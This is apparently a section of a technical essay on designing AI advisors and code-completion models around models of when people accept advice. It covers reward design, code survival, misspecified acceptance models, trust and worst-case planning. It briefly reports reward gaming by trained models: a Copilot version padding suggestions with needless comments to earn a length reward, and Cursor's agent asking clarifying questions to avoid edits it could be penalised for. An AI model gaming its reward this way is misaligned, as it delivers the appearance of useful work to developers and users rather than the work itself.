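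Timing alone may also change acceptance. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a deployment in three phases. Programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without an added delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to how often they had been accepting suggestions. The phases ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed to the higher rates. The number of accepted suggestions fell from 267 in the first phase to 192 in the third, although the phases may have differed in length.

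### Training the model on acceptances

A filter can only hide bad suggestions. Cursor's developers wanted the model itself to stop producing them, so they trained it by reinforcement learning. The model produces varied suggestions, each response from a user becomes a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with this reward:

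- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that the user rejects
- 0 for showing nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows nothing below that level. Nobody has to build a separate acceptance model, because the suggestion model must itself learn when acceptance is likely enough. For any other threshold τ, the designer would set the rewards to 1 − τ for an accepted suggestion, −τ for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

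The reward has the same form as the time-saving formula. An acceptance adds 1 and reading a suggestion subtracts 0.25, so choosing a 25% target assumes that one acceptance makes up for reading four suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

The method needs responses to the current version of the model because the formula for improving it assumes that version made the suggestions. Cursor therefore repeatedly releases a new version to users, collects their responses and updates the model. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This process also avoids relying on acceptance records from an older advisor.

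The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. GitHub has published similar figures for three 2025 versions of its next edit suggestions, which propose new code and changes to existing code. The last column below multiplies the changes in the same way, assuming that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

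| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release clearly gave programmers more code that they wanted to accept. The others mainly showed them fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. That helps if reading suggestions takes much time or effort, but a reader who saw only the higher acceptance rates could think the assistants were writing more of the code.

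### Short and safe suggestions

Training on acceptance can also change what the model suggests. Suppose the model can either finish the current word or propose a whole function. Programmers take 1 second to read the word, accept it 80% of the time, and save 3 seconds when they do. They take 6 seconds to read the function, accept it 30% of the time, and save 40 seconds when they do.

| | Reward (p − 0.25) | Average time saved |
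|---|---|---|
| Finish the word | 0.55 | 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 seconds |
| Propose the function | 0.05 | 0.3 × 40 − 6 = 6 seconds |

The simple reward strongly favours the word, although the function saves about four times as much time.

GitHub ran into this problem with Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to think that this favoured large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then added other goals, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. Because this rewarded length, an early version trained by reinforcement learning padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments, and the developers had to penalise such padding.

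Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, a 2026 account of another completion model, argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, because a model could achieve it by making suggestions only when the next step is obvious. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed for more accepted code in total. It also found that some users thought a model too aggressive while others thought the same model too timid, so it let users choose how aggressive the model should be. People may differ in how long they take to read a suggestion or how much an interruption bothers them, so a display rule with one threshold can't suit them all.

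The newest Copilot model uses acceptance less directly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward from a second language model, which passes or fails each suggestion on criteria such as correctness and whether the edit is necessary. Copilot's developers revised this grader's instructions over 24 rounds to make its verdicts agree better with recorded acceptances and dismissals. The instructions are therefore partly a model of acceptance written in ordinary language. The grader's agreement improved on the examples used to revise it, which doesn't show how well it predicts responses outside those examples.

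In live tests, the developers track accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, and how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. The final model and its new display settings reduced dismissals by 10%, but the reduction was not significant after a correction for testing many measures. The estimated changes in retained characters were slightly negative and also not significant. With the model held fixed, a display change that prevented ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22%.

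### What happens to the code later

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) followed code up to the point where programmers commit it, or save it to the project's history. Their data cover almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting the next few lines. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced reached a commit. People deleted about 30% of it, and the agents themselves overwrote most of the rest.

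In sessions where the agent wrote practically everything the user committed, 65.0% of the code survived to a commit, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per committed line in the first group as in the second. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate could mean either that the code was better or that people checked it less. The vulnerabilities make the second explanation more worrying, though the tasks may also have differed, and all the data come from developers who chose to share their sessions.

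Agent-written code that a project accepts can last as long as human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 sets of changes that open-source projects had accepted. They compared agent and human code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly Copilot, was generally not modified sooner than human code. The only exceptions came from comparisons that counted blocks of lines and tracked them by line number.

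For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. Its code appeared to be modified sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated each line as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. A designer who rewards code survival would therefore have to choose how to measure it, which could determine which assistant looks better.

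Survival is also a poor measure of unnoticed harm. Suppose that accepting a suggestion adds a 2% chance of a bug that takes ten minutes to fix. That adds an expected 12 seconds of work per acceptance, which in the earlier example reduces the saving from 17 seconds to 5 and raises the display threshold from 0.24 to 0.80. If the bug surfaced a month later, neither the acceptance nor the next five minutes would reveal that extra time.

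Programmers' own impressions may not reveal it either. De Moor and colleagues cite research in which acceptance rates tracked how productive people felt. They also cite a trial of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI made them 20% faster when it made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

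Cursor has moved part of its training towards later outcomes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains its coding agent on users' responses to the agent's work. In a live test in 2026, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. During training, however, the agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers changed the reward.

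## What happens when the acceptance model is wrong

Every acceptance model simplifies how people behave, so some misspecification is unavoidable. It may cost almost nothing, or it may lead the designer to choose the worse of two advisors. Much depends on what the designer got wrong:

- **Wrong threshold.** People do switch between the advice and their own judgment at some level of confidence, but not at the level the designer assumed.
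- **Wrong form of response.** People don't use a threshold at all. They may accept everything, for example, or accept at random.
- **Differences between people.** The model describes an average person whom few people resemble. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which a mix of distinct strategies described a population better than a single average process.
- **Behaviour that changes with the advisor.** The model was right about the advisor people used when the designer collected the data, but they respond differently to the new one.

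### Models A and B with other people

Model A gives every case a confidence of 0.74, while Model B gives 0.95 on half the cases and 0.5 on the rest. The earlier comparison used a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, which give a threshold of 0.75. The table uses the same values and varies only how people respond.

| Response | Team utility with A | Team utility with B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
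| Threshold of 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Threshold of 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accept nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accept half the cases at random | 0.49 | 0.475 | −0.015 |
| Accept everything | 0.48 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

A wrong threshold does little harm here. B remains the better advisor at any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.95, because people still accept the confident half of its recommendations and solve the other cases themselves. But if people accept at random, B's confidence has no effect on what they do, and its lower standalone accuracy makes it the worse advisor.

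People don't have to respond to confidence perfectly for B to be useful. Accepting one of B's confident recommendations gains 0.4 over solving the case, and accepting a doubtful one loses 0.5. If people accept the confident ones with probability p₁ and the doubtful ones with probability p₂, the team utility is

0.5 + 0.2 · p₁ − 0.25 · p₂

B therefore improves on having no advisor only if p₁ is more than 1.25 times p₂. People who accept 80% of the confident recommendations and 60% of the doubtful ones get 0.51. If they accept 60% and 50%, they get 0.495 and would do better alone.

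The average over a mixed population can hide this problem. Suppose some people follow the threshold of 0.75 and the rest accept everything. B has a higher average than A once 13% of people follow the threshold, and a higher average than no advisor once 20% do. But the people who accept everything still get only 0.45, less than they would get working alone.

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) also found that errors in some inputs do far more damage than errors in others. The researchers planned an AI's advice with one wrong input at a time, then ran it in the true model. A 50% error in the input that mattered least reduced the value of the advice by only 1.5%. The input that mattered most was a rule for filling in missing features, where a 20% error reduced the value by 5.9% and a 50% error reduced it by 19.0%.

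### Weights for the wrong thresholds

Mahmood and colleagues tested wrong thresholds in their simulated college admissions. The officers' self-confidence was around 0.9 for applicants from the privileged group and 0.6 for the others, in line with their accuracy. The researchers considered five distributions of thresholds between 0.5 and 1, trained one advisor with the best weights for each, and paired every advisor with officers from all five distributions.

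The best weight for a case is the probability that the officer will follow the advice on that case. The table gives these weights for the two typical levels of self-confidence.

| Officers' thresholds | Weight at 0.6 | Weight at 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near 0.5 or near 1 (U-shaped) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Spread evenly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Mostly in the middle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.6 |
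| Mostly low | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Always 0.75 | 1 | 0 | no limit |

Weights that matched the officers' true thresholds improved decisions most. Weights based on the wrong threshold distribution usually still gave a notable gain over a standard advisor, which weights all cases equally. The exception was when the true distribution was U-shaped.

The ratios suggest an explanation. With U-shaped thresholds, many officers accept either almost everything or almost nothing. Those who accept almost everything use the advice even on cases where they are confident, so mistakes there matter more than the other weights imply. The best weights for this group are the closest to equal, and all the others sacrifice too much accuracy on the confident cases.

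Suppose a designer can prevent 6 of an advisor's mistakes on 50 doubtful cases by allowing 20 more on 50 confident ones. This reduces the mistakes people adopt only if they accept advice more than 20/6, or about 3.3, times as often on the doubtful cases as on the confident ones. A designer who assumes evenly spread thresholds would make the trade. But if the true distribution is U-shaped, with people accepting 70% of recommendations on doubtful cases and 30% on confident ones, they would adopt 20 × 0.30 − 6 × 0.70 = 1.8 more mistakes per hundred cases.

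Mahmood and colleagues recommend a default weight of 1 − C because it gave reasonable gains in many cases. Their method also often did much better than standard training in a further simulation, where thresholds fell in narrow ranges centred anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. But the simulated officers always used some threshold, so none of these tests covers people who respond in another way.

### TeamRules with an unfamiliar doctor

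To test a different kind of error, Wolczynski and colleagues trained TeamRules on heart disease cases using a fairly good acceptance model (ROC-AUC above 0.9). They then paired the unchanged advisor with simulated doctors whose probability of accepting advice contained more and more random noise.

The advisor added less value the more the doctors' behavior differed from the acceptance model. In some cases where there was little room for improvement, such as at higher reconciliation costs, the team did worse with the advisor than the doctor did alone. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* reports that the earlier version of the advisor still outperformed other rule-based advisors when its estimates of acceptance were imperfect.

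The formula for selective advising shows how large such losses can be. Advice that contradicts the doctor gains p(2q − 1) − α on average. Suppose the advice is right with probability q = 0.8, the reconciliation cost α is 0.1, and the designer believes that the doctor accepts the advice with probability p = 0.5.

| True probability of acceptance | Gain per contradiction |
|---|---|
| 0.5, as assumed | 0.20 |
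| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 |
| 0 | −0.10 |

If the advice is more likely right than wrong, a mistaken p can't cause a loss of more than α per contradiction. At worst, the doctor spends time on advice and then ignores it. This would explain why the losses appeared at higher reconciliation costs.

The limit holds only if acceptance is unrelated to whether the advice is right. Suppose q is 0.7, and a doctor accepts 20% of the right contradictions but 60% of the wrong ones. Her average acceptance rate is 32%, so a designer who knew only this average would predict a gain of 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.13 per contradiction before costs. In fact, the advice corrects 0.14 mistakes per contradiction and creates 0.18, a net loss of 0.04. Random noise is unlikely to produce such a pattern, so the test probably understates the harm a systematic error could do.

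A high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee that the acceptance model's probabilities are accurate, because it measures only whether the model ranks cases correctly. Halving every predicted probability would leave the ROC-AUC unchanged but would make the advisor withhold much of its useful advice.

### A check before use

Wolczynski and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The expert first uses the finished advisor on validation cases where mistakes do no harm, and the designer blocks the advisor if it lowers the value of the expert's decisions. In most simulations, the advisor was not harmful, so the check made no difference. In the others, the check prevented the advisor from lowering the value of the decisions.

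The check takes the expert's time and needs cases with known answers. It is imprecise when there are few such cases. The heart disease data had 87 validation patients. If an advisor contradicts a real doctor on 26 of them and she accepts half the time, only 13 decisions change. Chance could easily shift the difference between corrections and new mistakes by three or four, which is about 0.04 per patient. The check would therefore often miss a loss of 0.04 on each of the 26 contradictions, which is only about 0.01 per patient. It is more likely to catch an advisor that does serious damage.

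### Fitting acceptance under one advisor and building another

TeamRules learns about acceptance from a doctor's responses to a general-purpose model, then uses what it learned to build a different advisor. Most methods that fit acceptance to data do something similar, because the new advisor doesn't exist yet when the data is collected.

The acceptance model can be wrong for two reasons. The new advisor may show people something they rarely saw before, such as high confidence on a hard case, so the designer has to guess how they will respond. People may also respond differently to the same recommendation because the advisor's other recommendations have changed their opinion of it. The TeamRules simulations exclude the second possibility because the simulated doctors use the same formula for every advisor.

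In the example from the discussion of disagreement, the Corrector is wrong on 25% of hard cases and disagrees with people on 40% of easy ones. The Agreeable advisor is wrong on 30% of hard cases and disagrees with people on 10% of easy ones. People alone get half the hard cases wrong. Suppose an old advisor disagreed with people on 10% of easy cases, and they followed 90% of its advice on hard ones. The designer assumes people will follow 90% of any new advisor's advice on hard cases, but the share they follow falls by one percentage point for every percentage point of disagreement on easy cases.

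| | Predicted team error on hard cases | Actual team error on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Corrector | 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 50% = 27.5% | 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35% |
| Agreeable | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32% | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32% |

The designer chooses the Corrector, expecting it to do 4.5 points better than the Agreeable advisor, but it does 3 points worse. The acceptance model was accurate for the old advisor, so more data from the same source wouldn't have revealed the problem.

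Whether the designer's choice is right depends on how much disagreement reduces people's reliance on the advisor. If it reduced reliance by only half as much, the choice would be right, because the team error would be 30% with the Corrector and 31% with the Agreeable advisor. Lu and Yin's experiment suggests that the real effect is closer to this weaker one.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) relates this kind of change to performative prediction, the study of models whose release shifts the data they are supposed to describe.

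### Trust that changes during use

Acceptance can also change while the advisor stays the same. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from descriptions of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version that only laypeople used.

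Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When they first disagreed with a correct diagnosis, they went on to accept it 32% of the time if their trust was low and 60% of the time otherwise. A model with one fixed acceptance probability would be wrong in both situations.

Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These figures overstate how well trust predicts a single decision, because they are based on averages at each level of trust. The averages also pool all participants, so part of the correlation may come from lasting differences between trusting and sceptical people.

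Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the AI's behaviour according to the latest trust rating. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

| Shown only when | Effect on the targeted error | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is low: supporting reasons | Rejection of right advice fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
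| Trust is high: opposing reasons | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

These figures cover only disagreements at the relevant level of trust. The comparison is imperfect because the explanations may have affected who reached that level, and each group had only 20 or 30 people. Still, using both kinds of explanation gave the best overall results, and showing either kind all the time worked less well. Showing doctors supporting explanations all the time reduced their accuracy.

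Forcing a ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced the acceptance of wrong advice. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

An advisor that adapts in this way has to know how much people trust it. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to identify moments of low and high trust. A real system would probably have to keep asking people how much they trust it, which would add to their work.

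*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that when an AI got worse during use, performance dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered as people adapted. An acceptance model may also transfer poorly between groups. In the same study, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, but only from 51% to 44% in a task for dermatology professionals. The dermatology group resisted bad advice better but also took less of the good advice. The tasks differed too, so expertise may not fully explain these results.

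### Averaging and planning for the worst

A designer who is unsure how people behave can average over the possibilities, as Mahmood and colleagues do for thresholds by using weights. Averaging is simple, but it needs a believable probability for each kind of behaviour, and it can work badly for a minority, such as the people who accept everything from Model B.

To plan for the worst case, a designer needs only a list or range of possible behaviours. The designer picks the option whose worst result is best, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's maximin rule. For the responses in the table of Models A and B, the worst result is 0.48 with A, 0.45 with B and 0.50 with no advisor. The designer would therefore use no advisor, which gives up a gain of 0.20 if people follow the threshold. A less extreme rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best option for how people actually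 behave. B's largest regret is 0.05, compared with at least 0.20 for the other two options, so the designer would choose B under this rule.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet apply worst-case planning to sequences of decisions. In the two-drug example, the old drug is worth 5, and the new one is worth 10 or −20 depending on whether the doctor later halves the dose. Suppose the designer knows only that her adherence, θ, lies between 0.75 and 0.95.

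| Recommendation | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.95 | Average of the two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Old drug | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A designer who thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.95 would recommend the new drug. A cautious designer would recommend the old drug, which gives up a gain of 3.3 if θ is 0.95 but avoids a loss of 1.9 if θ is 0.75.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the cautious designer can plan for the lowest adherence in the range. The best advice at that level is at least as good as the person's habit in every state, because otherwise the advisor would recommend the habit. Following this advice more often therefore never makes the outcome worse. The same advice also gives the best worst-case result when adherence varies from step to step, as long as it never falls below that level.

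The designer then needs only a reliable lower limit for θ, which is easier to estimate than θ itself. But if the limit is very low, the advisor may only recommend what the person already does. In this example, the advisor recommends the old drug if the limit is below 0.83.

A similar method works when the designer is unsure of the person's habits. The designer plans for the worst habits that are close to the recorded ones, which is practical if the possible habits in one state don't depend on those in another. But if the person will follow the advice in only a limited number of states, and the designer assumes these will be the most damaging set, even computing the value of a given plan is intractable in general.

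### What a designer can guarantee without data on the person

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether any way of combining two opinions is always safe. In their setup, each party gives a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, for example by following the more confident party or averaging the two. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate party.

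A proof shows that the only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when the other party is completely certain. Any other rule does worse than both parties in some settings.

Suppose a doctor and an advisor each estimate the probability of disease for 100 patients.

| | Advisor gives 0.8 | Advisor gives 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives 0.8 | 40 of 40 are ill | 0 of 10 are ill |
| Doctor gives 0.3 | 0 of 10 are ill | 15 of 40 are ill |

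Both are calibrated, since 40 of the 50 patients each rates at 0.8 are ill, as are 15 of the 50 each rates at 0.3. Alone, each would be right about 75 of the 100 patients. For the 20 patients they disagree about, one is 80% sure the patient is ill and the other is 70% sure the patient is well. Following the more confident one gives the wrong answer for all 20, so the team is right about only 65 patients. Averaging their estimates gives 0.55, which leads to the same mistakes.

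Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each party's accuracy over all cases, not over the cases where the other party disagrees. Even a confidence of 0.95 may be far too high in those cases. Only complete certainty is safe, because then nothing the other party believes can change the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. This is safe, but it gives up any gain on cases where neither party is certain.

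Records that pair both opinions with the outcomes would solve the problem in this example. They would show that patients are well whenever the two opinions disagree, and a rule based on these records would be right about 85 patients. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either such data or independent errors, and nobody can ensure that a person and a model make independent errors.

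The theorem shows that a rule can fail, not that it usually will. It also covers only accuracy, so an advisor without this guarantee could still be worth using because it saves effort. But the theorem means that the designer needs to know both when a doctor accepts advice and how often the doctor is right when she disagrees with the advisor.

### Refitting after release

The designer can also collect new data once people are using the advisor and refit the acceptance model. This directly addresses changes in behaviour caused by the new advisor, but may not lead to a better advisor.

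In the earlier example, the designer releases the Corrector and finds that people now follow 60% of its advice on hard cases, not 90%. With the new figure, the model predicts a team error of 35% for the Corrector and 38% for the Agreeable advisor. The prediction for the Corrector is now right, so the designer keeps that advisor. But people would follow 90% of the Agreeable advisor's advice, and the team error would be 32%. The Corrector will still look better each time the designer refits the model, because the model assumes the same acceptance rate for both advisors and the Corrector is more accurate on hard cases.

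To discover the mistake, the designer has to either run a trial that gives the two advisors to different groups of people, or model how acceptance depends on the advisor's disagreements. During the trial, some people work with the worse advisor.

Refitting also takes time. Estimating an acceptance rate of around one half with a standard error of five percentage points requires about 100 disagreements. A doctor who disagrees with the advisor on one case in ten would need to see about 1,000 patients to produce that many, and her trust may have changed by then. Cursor can update its code completion model every couple of hours only because it has so many users.

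Wolczynski and colleagues suggest monitoring an advisor's performance and retraining it when the results get worse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point to existing methods for learning under changing conditions, some of which assume that behaviour stays constant for a while and then jumps, while others assume that it drifts slowly. They warn that a model of why adherence changes may be misspecified too.

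Monitoring works best when people quickly learn whether the advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that such feedback may be uncommon outside the laboratory, since the results of financial or career advice can take a long time to appear. Until then, acceptance may stay steady because people don't yet know how good the advisor is.
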